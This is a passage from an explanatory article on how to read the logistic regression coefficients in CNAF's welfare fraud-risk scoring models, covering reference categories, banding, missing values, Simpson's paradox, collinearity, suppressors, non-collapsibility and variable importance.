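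Combining a penalty with a reference category causes a more serious problem, because the choice of reference, which is usually arbitrary, then affects the predictions. As *Sparse modeling of categorial explanatory variables* (2011) points out, the penalty shrinks the difference between each category and the reference. A lasso can shrink a difference to exactly zero, which merges the category with the reference, but it can merge two other categories only by merging both with the reference.

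Ben Dror (2025), in *R2VF*, describes a model that predicts income from ten cities. The analyst chooses city A as the reference because it has the most people, but it also has the highest incomes. Small cities with little data can merge only with A, so the model overestimates their incomes. Ben Dror instead ranks the categories with a first penalised model, then penalises the differences between neighbours in the ranking. In a simulation with 26 cities and seven true levels of effect, this method produced nine groups. On data from American road accidents, it predicted whether someone died better than an ordinary lasso on the categories did, with less than a third as many coefficients. For an agency that wants to publish a short table, merging similar categories this way is more defensible than merging them with the reference category.

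### Dummies that cannot change alone

Often the rest of the file could not stay the same, although holding everything else fixed requires it to. In the 2026 model, the odds ratio of 1.9 for households that file quarterly declarations comes from a variable about child support.

| Child support in quarterly declarations, past 24 months | Share of sample | In the target | Odds ratio (model 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
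| Not concerned | 45% | 7% | 1 |
| Yes | 5% | 28% | 1.9 |
| No | 50% | 26% | 1.9 |

If "no" were the reference, the odds ratio would be 1.0 for "yes" and 0.53 for "not concerned". Child support itself makes practically no difference to the score.

The shares in CNAF's table also suggest that the variable really marks quarterly declarations. In the past twelve months, 40% of the sampled households received in-work benefit and 17% received the RSA (revenu de solidarité active), the French minimum income benefit. Both require quarterly declarations, and between 40% and 57% of households received at least one of them, depending on the overlap. The "yes" and "no" categories, which cover a longer period, together contain 55% of households. La Quadrature du Net's *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries* also lists some housing aid and disability benefit as requiring these declarations.

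In its comment in the table, CNAF correctly explains that the increase is the same whether a household declares that it receives child support or that it does not. But the summary diagram in CNAF's January 2026 note, in both the original and laid-out editions, lists the presence of child support among the factors that increase risk. A separated parent who looked only at the diagram would wrongly conclude that declaring child support had raised the household's score.

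In its court submission, La Quadrature du Net presents the 1.9 as discrimination based on family situation and economic vulnerability. It acknowledges that the figure applies whether or not the household declared child support, and adds in a footnote that only households that are "not concerned" have the neutral value of 1. The claim about family situation is weak if the variable really marks quarterly declarations, because the 1.9 would then also apply to single people without children. The claim about economic vulnerability is stronger, since these declarations go with means-tested benefits. In an earlier article, the group had warned that CNAF could stop naming minimum-income benefits in the model and still target their recipients through a variable that counts events linked to quarterly declarations. The 2026 model still includes the benefits by name, so the child-support variable adds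 to their effect.

This also complicates the odds ratio of 2.7 for receiving more than 250 euros a month of in-work benefit. The otherwise identical household in that comparison must also have filed quarterly declarations, either for another benefit or for in-work benefit that ended more than a year ago. If neither household has received the RSA in the past year, even fewer households qualify for the comparison. The model can produce the 2.7 even when the sample contains few suitable pairs of households, because it assumes that the effects add up on the raw-score scale.

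Other variables in model 1 are tied together in the same way:

- A child over 19 has an odds ratio of 1.5. But such a child is also old enough to appear in the variable for children's activity, which has odds ratios of 1.5 for a student, 1.6 for a child without an activity and 1.0 for an employee. Compared with a household that has no child of working age, a household with a 20-year-old student has 2.25 times the odds, while one with a 20-year-old employee has 1.5 times the odds.
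- The family supplement (complément familial) goes to families with at least three children, who usually receive family allowances as well. The higher rate of the supplement has an odds ratio of 1.6, but family allowances above 335 euros a month have one of 0.8, so the two together give 1.28.

Model 2 has no variable for children's activity, and its odds ratio for a child over 19 is 2.1, compared with 1.5 in the other model. The omission may explain part of the increase, because the coefficient for an older child then includes the effect of everything that typically goes with having one. The two models also deal with different overpayments, which could also explain the increase.

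A reader who wants to explain a real household's score should add up the coefficients that necessarily occur together before interpreting any of them.

### Amounts and durations in bands

CNAF's bands let the model represent a relationship that rises and then falls, which a single coefficient for the quantity could not do. However, the model's output jumps at each band's limit.

It often helps to compare a band with the one below it instead of with the reference. In model 1, the odds ratios for in-work benefit are 1.2 up to 150 euros a month, 1.9 from 150 to 250 and 2.7 above that. The steps from one band to the next are therefore 1.2, 1.58 and 1.42. A household whose average rises from 249 to 251 euros crosses only the last step, so its odds rise by 42%, not the 170% that separates the top band from the reference. Ben Dror's method uses these steps as coefficients, so that a lasso penalty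 can merge neighbouring bands that differ little in the data.

The jumps can go in both directions. In the model that CNAF used from 2014, a household's score went down if its last email was less than two months ago, up if it was three or four months ago, and down again from the fifth month. Lighthouse Reports could not find out how CNAF had chosen these limits and called them seemingly arbitrary.

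The 2018 table shows a similar pattern, with published odds ratios. One variable counts the months since the last "person modification" event on the file. Compared with households that had no such event in the past 18 months, the odds ratio is 0.3 for one to three months, 1.1 for four to 13 months and 0.4 for 14 to 18 months. A household's odds are therefore multiplied by about 3.7 from the third month to the fourth. If nothing else changes, a probability of 20% in the third month becomes 48% in the fourth and drops to 25% in the 14th. It's hard to think of anything in real households that would produce this pattern, and CNAF gives no explanation in the table.

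Some uneven bands have a reason. In model 1, the odds ratio for the RSA is 1.3 below 545 euros a month, 1.2 between 545 and 560, and 1.8 above 560. CNAF explains that the narrow middle band is around the standard amount for a single person with no other income, who has less to get wrong in a declaration. The band in effect identifies a group of people rather than a range of amounts, and it will keep doing so only if CNAF moves the limits whenever benefit rates rise. Otherwise a rate increase could push the same people above 560 euros and multiply their odds by 1.5.

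A summary of a banded variable can also be wrong for most of the people it describes. CNAF states in its diagram that family allowances reduce risk. Yet the odds ratio is 1 for households that receive less than 155 euros a month, and these make up about 60% of households with family allowances.

The limits of a category may also depend on the data. CNAF tested 18, 19 and 20 as the age limit for older children, found all three significant and kept 19 because it had the strongest correlation with the target. This is common practice, and here the choice probably made little difference. But if an analyst tries many limits and keeps the one with the largest contrast, the coefficient will tend to exaggerate the real difference, and an ordinary confidence interval will be too narrow. The working group had a different objection to the employment variable. It found the categories unintuitive because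 CNAF had based them on differences in overpayment risk rather than on who was working, and it recommended that CNAF explain the division or change it.

### Unknown values

The 2018 model treats missing values in administrative files as a category of their own, which keeps the household in the model without guessing the value. The coefficient of that category then reflects whatever caused the value to be missing.

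| Category in the 2018 model | Reference | Share of sample | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing status unknown | Unfurnished rental | 34.5% | 0.8 |
| Quarterly income missing | Quarterly income of zero | 59.2% | 0.7 |
| Household earnings unknown | No earnings | 2.1% | 1.5 |

The first two gaps are too common to be clerical errors. CNAF records housing status for households that receive housing aid, the RSA or in-work benefit, so most households marked "unknown" probably receive none of them. Missing quarterly income probably means that the household did not have to declare any. A family that receives only family allowances would tend to be in both categories, with a combined odds ratio of 0.56, but a household would not get this reduction by leaving a form blank.

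Unknown earnings, by contrast, are rare and go with a higher score, perhaps because these households failed to provide information that CNAF needed. The choice of reference category matters here too. Households with the highest earnings have an odds ratio of 0.3, so if the earnings of one of these households were missing from the file, the model would give it five times the odds it otherwise would.

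In the 2026 model, the category "other types of activity" for children combines those whose activity is not on record with interns, apprentices, and unemployed and school-age children. CNAF attributes their shared odds ratio of 1.2 to mistakes in declaring income for some of them and to unreported changes of status for others. A single coefficient cannot show whether both explanations are right. A coefficient for missing data may also become unsuitable if an agency starts to collect the missing item automatically, because the households that remain "unknown" will be a different group.

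### Rare categories

In model 1, households with a recent change in self-employment have an odds ratio of 1.8. They make up 1% of the 12,000 sampled files, or about 120. Of these, 46% were in the target, which gives roughly 55 files in it and 65 outside. Among the other households, about 2,020 were in the target and 9,860 were not. The formula used above for significance tests gives the standard error:

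√(1/55 + 1/65 + 1/2,020 + 1/9,860) = 0.185

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the coefficient. On the odds-ratio scale, its limits are 1.8 divided and multiplied by e^(1.96 × 0.185), or 1.44, which gives a range of about 1.25 to 2.6. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the two small numbers, 55 and 65, and more files from other households would hardly reduce it.

This is a rough estimate, not a figure from CNAF. Since it ignores the other 16 variables, the true interval is probably wider. The published share is also rounded, so "1%" could mean anything from 60 to 180 files. With 60 files, the interval would run from about 1.1 to 3.0. The data suggest these households have higher odds, but they cannot show whether the increase is nearer to 25% or 150%.

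CNAF nevertheless applies the coefficient to the whole country. If the category also makes up 1% of the 13.8 million households that CNAF scores each month, about 138,000 households get an odds ratio estimated from about 120 files. The absent-partner category in the 2018 model was even smaller, at 0.4%. In a sample of 12,000, it would have contained 48 households, 14 of them in the target, and its odds ratio of 2.3 would have an interval of about 1.2 to 4.3. A category this small also makes a poor reference, because its uncertainty would carry over to every other coefficient of the variable.

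An agency can make the coefficient of a rare category more reliable by merging the category with a similar one. Model 2 replaces the change in self-employment with any self-employment in the past 24 months, which covers 2% of the sample. The odds ratio is again 1.8, but with twice as many files the rough interval narrows to between 1.4 and 2.3. The new category is less specific because it groups people who have run a stable business for years with those who have just started or stopped.

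## Why can a coefficient's sign contradict a group's actual rate?

CNAF's 2018 model gave an odds ratio of 0.8 for households where a score-based check in the past 18 months had found nothing wrong. Yet in CNAF's 2018 table, 22.5% of these households were in the target, about twice the sample average. CNAF had picked them for a check because of their high scores, and many of the traits behind those scores were probably still on file. The raw rate compares these households with the whole sample, while the coefficient compares them with households that have the same values for every other variable.

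Model 1 of the 2026 system has roughly 35 categories with an odds ratio other than 1. In five of them, the raw rates differ in the opposite direction from the odds ratio. The last column of the table gives the odds ratio calculated from the two rates alone.

| Category in model 1 | Odds ratio | In the target | In the target, reference category | Raw odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family allowances above 525 euros a month | 0.8 | 29% | 19% | 1.74 |
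| Welfare support plan on file | 0.9 | 30% | 17% | 2.09 |
| Income of 0.4 to 0.6 times the minimum wage | 0.8 | 23% | 15% | 1.69 |
| Student housing confirmed for the summer | 1.8 | 17% | 18% | 0.93 |
| Family supplement at the standard rate | 1.4 | 14% | 17% | 0.79 |

Chance could account for some of these signs. The rough formula for standard errors gives the odds ratio for a support plan a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.2, so its true value could be above 1. The two rates for student housing are only half a standard error apart. But chance can't explain the gap between 0.9 and 2.09.

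CNAF's comments do not always fit the raw rates and the odds ratios equally well. For the income variable, CNAF writes that errors are more likely when income is not zero. The raw rates support this, since 15% of households with no income were in the target, compared with 23% of those with incomes of 0.4 to 0.6 times the minimum wage. However, the odds ratio of 0.8 for the second group does not support it.

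### Who is in the comparison

Support plans are for recipients of the RSA, the minimum income benefit, whom CNAF's partners are helping back into work. Across the three RSA bands in the 2026 table, about 32% of households were in the target. Households with a plan were slightly less likely to be in the target, at 30%, and the odds ratio between those two rates is about 0.9, the same as the model's. The 17% rate in the reference category comes mostly from households that don't receive the RSA.

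The score still includes the high raw rate through other variables. A household with a plan normally has an odds ratio of at least 1.2 for the RSA and 1.9 for quarterly declarations. With the plan's own odds ratio of 0.9, its odds are at least 1.2 × 1.9 × 0.9 = 2.05 times those of an otherwise identical household with none of the three.

The 2018 model contains a similar case. Households with a child whom only one parent had legally recognised had an odds ratio of 0.7, but 16.9% of them were in the target, compared with about 11% of the whole sample. The table links this variable to the family support allowance, which CNAF (2025) describes as a benefit for people raising a child alone without the support of at least one of the child's parents. Recipients lose the allowance if they form a couple, according to *Family Support Allowance (FSA)*, a page on Service-Public, the French government's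 information site. Nearly all these households are therefore presumably lone parents, who already have an odds ratio of 1.7.

If all of them are, the published shares are enough to work out the rate for the remaining lone parents.

| Group in the 2018 sample | Share of sample | In the target |
|---|---|---|
| Lone parents, child recognised by one parent only | 3.0% | 16.9% |
| Other lone parents (calculated) | 15.4% | 19.1% |
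| Couples with children | 38.1% | 6.6% |
| Whole sample (calculated) | 100% | about 11% |

Among lone parents, households with such a child had a lower rate (16.9%) than those without (19.1%), which gives an odds ratio of 0.86. Adjusting for the model's other variables lowers it to 0.7. Couples can't receive the allowance, so the coefficient is based almost entirely on this comparison.

Multiplying the two odds ratios gives 1.7 × 0.7 = 1.19, so these households had higher odds than otherwise identical couples with children. But 1.19 is also the weighted average for all family statuses in the 2018 sample, so on these two variables together, a lone parent with such a child was no riskier than the average household. Other variables must explain the rest of their high raw rate. Long periods on the RSA (1.8) and an economically inactive claimant (1.4) are likely candidates, since both are probably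 common among lone parents who receive this allowance.

In linear regression, where the model predicts a quantity instead of a probability, there is an exact formula for this. For a variable A and one other variable B:

raw coefficient of A = coefficient of A + (coefficient of B × average difference in B between cases with and without A)

Each additional variable adds a term of the same form as the last one. The raw coefficient has the opposite sign to A's own coefficient whenever the sum of these extra terms is opposite in sign to A's own coefficient and larger in size. In logistic regression the formula is only approximate, for a reason explained below.

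Student housing shows the reverse, with a positive coefficient even though 17% of its households were in the target, compared with 18% of the whole sample. Most students probably file no quarterly declarations, and only 7% of households that file none were in the target. A rate of 17% is therefore high for people with such simple files, which is why the odds ratio is 1.8. In the 2018 sample, the raw rates agreed with the coefficient, since 18% of households with confirmed student housing were in the target, compared with about 11% of the others. The raw comparison has since changed sign because the rate for other households rose while the rate for student housing barely moved.

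Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when controlling for a category reverses a comparison of rates. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, treat it as one form of a broader "reversal paradox", in which a third variable can reverse, weaken or strengthen an association. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, dispute part of that grouping. Arah (2008) points out in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox* that choosing between the adjusted and unadjusted figures to measure an effect takes causal knowledge that statistical criteria can't supply, so an official can't make that choice from either classification.

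### Overlapping variables and unstable signs

A model can estimate a coefficient only from cases in which that variable differs and the others don't. When two variables nearly always occur together, few such cases exist and the estimates become unstable. Statisticians call this collinearity. With two variables whose correlation is r, the overlap multiplies the standard error of each coefficient by:

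1 / √(1 − r²)

This is exact in linear regression and a reasonable guide in logistic regression. Suppose both variables have a true coefficient of 0.3, and each standard error would be 0.1 if the variables were unrelated. If their correlation is 0.98, each standard error rises to 0.5. One sample might give coefficients of 0.8 and −0.2, and another might give −0.1 and 0.7. In more than half of samples, one of the two would be negative.

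The sum of the two coefficients is far more stable, with a standard error of only 0.1. A household with both characteristics would get nearly the same score from either sample, so the agency would notice nothing wrong with its predictions. But someone who read the coefficients as explanations would draw opposite conclusions from the two samples about which variable raises the score.

CNAF's main variables overlap less than this. In the 2026 sample, 40% of households received in-work benefit in the past year and 55% filed quarterly declarations in the past two. If every household in the first group is also in the second, the correlation between the two is 0.74, which makes the standard errors about 1.5 times as large as they would be with no correlation. With 12,000 files, the estimates for large categories are still precise enough to use.

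This contradiction is more likely in small categories. Only about 360 files had family allowances above 525 euros a month. All of them also had total benefits above 200 euros, and many probably had the family supplement. For files with the higher rate of the supplement, the three odds ratios multiply to 0.8 × 1.5 × 1.6 = 1.92. The data provide more evidence for this high combined figure than for the separate ratio of 0.8. Since the sample combines two annual surveys, CNAF could fit the model to each year separately and publish which signs stay the same.

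### Variables that cancel noise

A variable can even have a large coefficient when it has no association with the outcome at all. In the simplest example from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, one sensor records a brain signal mixed with interference from the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal perfectly:

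(signal + heartbeat) − heartbeat = signal

The best weights are 1 and −1. The second sensor is a suppressor variable, which improves the prediction only by removing noise from the first. A reader who took the size of the weights as a measure of importance would wrongly conclude that both sensors pick up the brain signal.

Another of their examples uses two measurements to classify cases into two groups. The first measurement has a correlation of 0.83 with the group, and the second has a correlation of only 0.04. The best linear combination raises the correlation to 0.92 by giving the second measurement twice the weight of the first. The example uses linear discriminant analysis, but with enough data of this kind a logistic regression would arrive at the same two-to-one ratio.

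Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a more everyday example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. With invented numbers, if normal pressure is 100 plus half a person's age, it is 120 at age 40 and 140 at age 80, so readings of 130 and 150 at those ages are both 10 above normal. To measure this difference, a model has to subtract half the age from the pressure, so age gets a negative coefficient even though the disease is equally common at every age. They add that a protected attribute can have a weight for the same reason, because the model may be removing that attribute's influence from another variable.

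CNAF's family allowances may work partly like this. Total benefits above 200 euros a month have an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and family allowances count towards that total. But CNAF says family allowances are less prone to declaration errors than benefits based on quarterly income, because it obtains most of the income data automatically. Households that receive 335 to 525 euros of family allowances have an odds ratio of 0.8, although 19% of them were in the target, the same share as among households that receive none. The 0.8 appears to offset part of the increase from total benefits, because family allowances carry little risk. A family that receives 400 euros a month, all of it in family allowances, has a combined odds ratio of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2.

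A perfect suppressor, which has exactly zero association with the target, is probably rare in administrative files. Partial suppression is harder to rule out, and an agency can't prevent it by choosing variables one at a time. *Submodularity in Statistics*, a 2015 paper on model selection, constructs an extreme case in which the full set of variables explains everything, but any model missing even one of them explains almost nothing. CNAF chose its variables partly by their correlation with the target, which tends to exclude suppressors, and partly by the performance of the whole model, which can include them.

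The coefficients show exactly how an agency calculates a score. For a reader who only wants to know that, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) goes too far in concluding that such examples refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. But the coefficients fail as a guide to which characteristics go with the outcome. To show that, Haufe and Meinecke convert the weights into a "pattern" that relates each variable separately to the model's output. In their two-to-one example, the pattern is 1 for the useful measurement and 0 for the useless one. CNAF's column of raw rates similarly shows each category's association with the target on its own.

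### An odds ratio can change without any overlap

So far, coefficients and raw rates have differed because the variables were related to one another. Odds ratios can also change when the variables are unrelated. Suppose two groups are the same size and half the people in each have some factor.

| | Without the factor | With the factor | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 9 |
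| Group B | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 9 |
| Both groups together | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 5.4 |

In group A, the odds go from 1/9 to 1, and in group B from 1 to 9, so the odds ratio is 9 in both. In the pooled data, the odds go from 0.43 to 2.33, an odds ratio of only 5.4. The group is not a confounder, because the factor is equally common in both groups. The factor's coefficient would be 1.69 in a model that contains only the factor and 2.20 in a model that also contains the group.

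Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. It arises because pooling averages probabilities, while the coefficient measures a difference in log-odds. Without the factor, the two groups have log-odds of −2.20 and 0, which average −1.10, but their pooled probability of 30% corresponds to log-odds of −0.85. With the factor, the average is 1.10 and the pooled value is 0.85. Pooling therefore reduces the difference made by the factor from 2.20 to 1.70.

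The gap can be much larger. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) describes an imaginary randomized trial in which the treatment multiplies every patient's odds by 10, and patients' starting risks range from almost 0 to almost 1. The odds ratio for the whole trial is only about 1.6, because most patients are so close to 0 or 1 that even ten times the odds hardly changes their probability. Daniel and colleagues call this gap an inevitable result of bending the curve to keep probabilities between 0 and 1. Differences and ratios of probabilities don't have this problem.

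Both odds ratios in the table are correct, 9 for a person whose group is known and 5.4 for the population as a whole. Without confounding, pooling moves an odds ratio towards 1 but never past it, so non-collapsibility can't explain the reversed signs in CNAF's table. But it can hide part of the other variables' effect. For in-work benefit above 250 euros, pooling alone would make the raw odds ratio smaller than the model's, so the overlap with other variables must be even stronger than the drop from 5.9 to 2.7 suggests.

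### Comparing coefficients between models

In logistic regression, adding a variable to a model can change another coefficient even when the added variable is not a confounder. Analysts often conclude from a large change that it is one, and Mood, in *Logistic Regression* (2010), warned fellow sociologists that this can be a mistake. In her artificial data on university entry, IQ and sex are unrelated, but both predict who goes to university. Adding sex to the model raises the odds ratio for IQ from 2.24 to 2.69, although sex cannot have confounded it.

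Mood explains this with a hidden tendency behind the yes-or-no outcome, such as a student's inclination to go to university. The model can't observe the scale of that tendency, so it sets the unexplained part of its variance to a constant, 3.29. When a new variable explains more, the unexplained part can't shrink, and the whole scale stretches instead, taking the other coefficients with it. Leaving out an unrelated variable has the opposite effect, and shrinks a coefficient by a factor of roughly:

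√3.29 / √(3.29 + b²v)

Here b is the coefficient of the omitted variable and v is its variance. In Mood's simulations, the true coefficient of interest was 1 and v was 1. Omitting a variable with a coefficient of 0.5 reduced the estimate to 0.95, and omitting one with a coefficient of 2 reduced it to 0.61, slightly below the formula's 0.67. The shift is largest when the added variable leaves little of the outcome unexplained. In a simulation in *Logistic Regression With Covariates* (Grogan-Kaylor, 2020), two almost unrelated variables and a little noise determine the outcome. Adding the second variable raises the coefficient of the first from 1.53 to 3.69, while in a linear regression on similar data it barely changes, from 1.02 to 1.01.

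Non-collapsibility can also hide real confounding. Karlson, Popham and Holm (2021), in *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits*, give an invented table in which the odds ratio is 2.67 in each of two groups and 2.30 in the pooled data. Confounding raises the pooled odds ratio, which would be only 1.76 if the two groups had the same mix of people with and without the factor. By the paper's measure, the group accounts for 32% of the pooled association. But an analyst who saw the odds ratio rise from 2.30 to 2.67 after adding the group to the model would think the pooled figure had been too low.

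The two influences can cancel out, leaving a coefficient unchanged despite confounding. Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021) found this in simulations in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*. They criticise the common rule that a 10% change in a coefficient indicates confounding, and recommend choosing confounders from knowledge of the subject. To measure the confounding, an analyst can reweight the data so that people with and without the factor have the same mix of other characteristics, then compare the results before and after.

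Average marginal effects, which are in percentage points, avoid most of the problem. In another of Mood's examples, adding an unrelated variable raises a coefficient from 0.63 to 1.01, while the average marginal effect stays at about 14 points. Average marginal effects still change, as they should, when the added variable is related to the variable of interest.

### Comparing coefficients between groups

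The same difficulty affects models fitted separately to each group. *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) analysed the promotions of 301 male and 177 female biochemists in American universities. Each published article raised a man's odds of promotion by about 8% and a woman's by about 4%, and the difference was statistically significant. It looked as if universities gave men more credit for the same work.

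But every other coefficient in the women's model was also closer to zero. Allison argues that women's careers at the time were more varied, so unmeasured factors may have mattered more for them and shrunk all their coefficients. Once he allowed the amount of unexplained variation to differ by sex, the difference between the men's and women's coefficients for articles was no longer significant. The two coefficients are therefore weak evidence that universities treated men and women differently, though they may have done so. A difference in sign would have been stronger evidence, because unexplained variation can shrink a coefficient without reversing its sign.

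Austria's job-seeker tool has 96 models, so it is tempting to compare a variable's coefficients across populations. If a variable had a coefficient of −0.3 in one population and −0.6 in another, the characteristic would not necessarily be twice as much of an obstacle in the second. The second coefficient might be further from zero only because that population's model predicts employment better.

Buis (2015) disputed how far these warnings go, replying to Mood in a talk also called *Logistic regression* that researchers often can do what they think they can do. There is a good case for that view when the coefficients explain an agency's score. A coefficient of −0.6 lowers a person's raw score by twice as much as one of −0.3, and a job seeker who wants to know how the AMS calculated the score needs no correction for unexplained variation. The correction matters to someone who uses the coefficients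 to compare labour markets.

### A child over 19 in CNAF's two models

Readers may also compare model 1 and model 2 in CNAF's 2026 table, which prints them side by side. The odds ratio for a child over 19 rises from 1.5 in model 1 to 2.1 in model 2, which has no variable for children's activity. A rough estimate from the published figures suggests that this omission could account for most of the increase. In model 1, the average odds ratio for the activity of a child of working age is about 1.4. If children over 19 have the same mix of activities as other children of working age, a household with one has about 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1 times the odds of a household with no child of working age. Some households without a child over 19 have a younger one of working age, which reduces the figure to about 2.0.

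Other categories fit this explanation. When a model drops variables, the coefficients of related ones tend to move back towards the raw comparison.

| Category | Model 1 (17 variables) | Model 2 (11 variables) | Raw odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child over 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Total benefits above 1,400 euros a month | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Two or more changes in RSA entitlement | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
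| Student housing confirmed | 1.8 | 1.21 | 0.93 |

Model 2 omits the amounts of RSA and family supplement, which probably raises the odds ratios for total benefits and RSA changes. It also omits the child-support variable, the marker of quarterly declarations, so it compares students less strictly with other households that file no such declarations, and the odds ratio for students falls. The odds ratio for in-work benefit above 250 euros instead moves slightly away from its raw value of 5.9, from 2.7 to 2.6.

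Model 2 also leaves out errors that pre-filled income should prevent. Unreported changes in children's situations may make up a larger share of the remaining errors, which would raise the odds ratio for older children even if both models had the same variables. Readers can't use the raw rates to check this, because CNAF publishes only one set for both models.

A change of scale is a less likely reason. Dropping useful variables shrinks the remaining coefficients, but the coefficient for an older child grows by 83%. The errors that remain after pre-filling could be easier to predict, which would enlarge all the coefficients by a similar factor, but the odds ratio for files managed by a legal guardian is 0.3 in both models. Chance is also unlikely to explain much, since about 720 sampled households had a child over 19 and CNAF used the same surveys for both models.

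CNAF could separate the two main explanations by fitting model 2's variables to model 1's target. An odds ratio near 2.1 for an older child would point to the missing variables, and one near 1.5 would point to the change in which errors the model predicts.

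## Which variables drive the scores?

The variables that drive CNAF's scores could be the ones with the largest coefficients, the ones that spread households' scores furthest apart, or the ones that account for a particular household's score. These can be quite different variables, and without further calculation a reader can identify only the first kind from a published table of coefficients.

### Large coefficients and large spreads

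In CNAF's 2018 table, a litigation case in the past twelve months has an odds ratio of 3.3, and the highest band of household earnings has one of 0.3. The coefficients are almost equal in size, at 1.19 and −1.20. But 0.8% of the sampled files had a litigation case, while 13% were in the top earnings band. Standardising shrinks the litigation coefficient to 0.11, while the one for the earnings band stays much larger:

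top earnings band: 1.20 × √(0.13 × 0.87) = 0.40

By this measure, the earnings band spreads the scores nearly four times as much. CNAF rounds the odds ratio to 0.3, so the second figure could be between 0.35 and 0.47, but the earnings band would still spread the scores more.

The earnings band is one category of a variable, and its coefficient depends on the reference category. A sounder method is to assign each household the coefficient of its category, with 0 for the reference, and calculate the standard deviation of those values. Changing the reference category adds the same amount to every household's value, so the standard deviation stays the same.

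| Variable in the 2018 model | Range of odds ratios | Standard deviation in the raw score |
|---|---|---|
| Household earnings | 0.3 to 1.5 | 0.47 |
| Pattern of quarterly income | 0.7 to 1.4 | 0.23 |
| Months on the RSA | 0.8 to 1.8 | 0.23 |
| Family status | 1 to 2.3 | 0.20 |
| Litigation case | 1 to 3.3 | 0.11 |

Earnings spread the scores about twice as much as any other variable in the model, even though litigation has the highest odds ratio.

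However, a standard deviation counts differences at the bottom of the ranking as much as those at the top, and CNAF checks only households at the top. Earnings have a large spread mainly because they push well-paid households far down the ranking. Litigation cases are rare, but if a household already scores fairly high, one could easily be enough to trigger an inspection.

The spread is also hard to divide between correlated variables. The variance of the raw score (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of the variables' own variances plus a term for each correlated pair. Suppose that no household in the top earnings band had also spent 13 months or more on the RSA. This long RSA category has an odds ratio of 1.8 and covers 16.8% of files. The earnings band would then account for a variance of 0.164, the long RSA period for 0.048, and the overlap between them for 0.031. The overlap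 is positive because well-paid households have their score lowered for their earnings and also avoid the increase for a long RSA period. About 13% of the combined variance therefore can't be assigned to either characteristic alone.

*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) divides up the overlap using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. The rule credits each variable with what it adds to the joint result, averaged over every order in which the variables could be added. Each variable gets its own variance if the variables are independent, but the result can be hard to interpret if they are not. *Feature Importance* (2023) calls the Shapley value "a complicated function of the joint distribution" even for a linear model with a simple, symmetrical structure.

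### Shuffling a variable or leaving it out

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a variable. The analyst shuffles that variable's values among the files, leaves the other variables unchanged, and checks how much worse the predictions become. Shuffling the litigation dummy would change its value in only 1.6% of files (2 × 0.008 × 0.992), while shuffling the dummy for the top earnings band would change it in 23%. The raw score moves by about 1.2 in each changed file, so this method will normally rank the earnings band higher too. In practice, the analyst should shuffle the whole earnings variable at once, because shuffling a single dummy would put some households in two bands and others in none.

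Unlike the standard deviation, permutation importance requires the actual outcomes, so CNAF could calculate it from its 12,000 surveyed files, but an outsider with only the published table could not. It is also less reliable when variables are related. Shuffling earnings, for example, would create well-paid households with long periods on the RSA, and the model's accuracy on such households is a poor guide to its accuracy on real ones.

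An alternative is to remove the variable, refit the model, and see how much accuracy is lost. For a linear model, *Feature Importance* gives the importance of variable j by this method as:

importance = βⱼ² × average of (Xⱼ − prediction of Xⱼ from the other variables)²

A variable's importance depends only on the part of it that the other variables can't predict. In the 2026 sample, in-work benefit and quarterly declarations could have a correlation of up to 0.74. If nothing else in the model were related to them, each would then have 1 − 0.74², or 45%, of the importance it would have if they were uncorrelated, because the other could partly replace it after refitting. With a correlation of 0.98, each would have only 4%, although shuffling either one might make the predictions much worse.

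These methods suit different decisions. Shuffling measures how much the existing model relies on a variable. An agency deciding whether to drop a sensitive variable should refit the model without it, since the model may predict almost as well without a variable that had a large coefficient.

### One household's score

A household that asks why its score is high needs an answer about its own file. For a linear score, the usual measure is the contribution of each variable:

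contribution = β × (x − average of x)

Here x is the household's value, and the average is over a comparison population. For a categorical variable, the equivalent is the coefficient of the household's category minus the average coefficient across that population. The next table shows this calculation, using the 2018 model, for an invented household, a lone parent with no earnings who has been on the RSA for more than a year.

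| Variable | Household's category | Its coefficient | Sample average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months on the RSA | 13 or more | 0.59 | 0.14 | +0.45 |
| Family status | Lone parent | 0.53 | 0.18 | +0.35 |
| Household earnings | None | 0 | −0.11 | +0.11 |
| Litigation case | No | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Together these four variables raise the household's raw score by 0.90 compared with the sample average, which multiplies its odds by about 2.5. Having no earnings is the reference category, so CNAF's table lists no increase for it. It still contributes 0.11 because earnings lower the average household's score. Litigation has an odds ratio of 3.3 but contributes almost nothing to the score of a household without a case.

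With all the model's variables included, the contributions add up to the difference between the household's raw score and the average raw score. *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020), a French review of methods for explaining models in insurance, derives this in one line:

Σ βⱼ(xⱼ − average of xⱼ) = (β₀ + Σ βⱼxⱼ) − (β₀ + Σ βⱼ × average of xⱼ)

The contributions are also Shapley values if the variables are independent. Suppose we start with the average raw score and replace each variable's average with the household's actual value, one variable at a time. Each replacement changes the raw score by β(x − average), regardless of the order, because the score is a sum. A Shapley value is the average change over all orders, so it equals the same figure. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) contains a formal proof.

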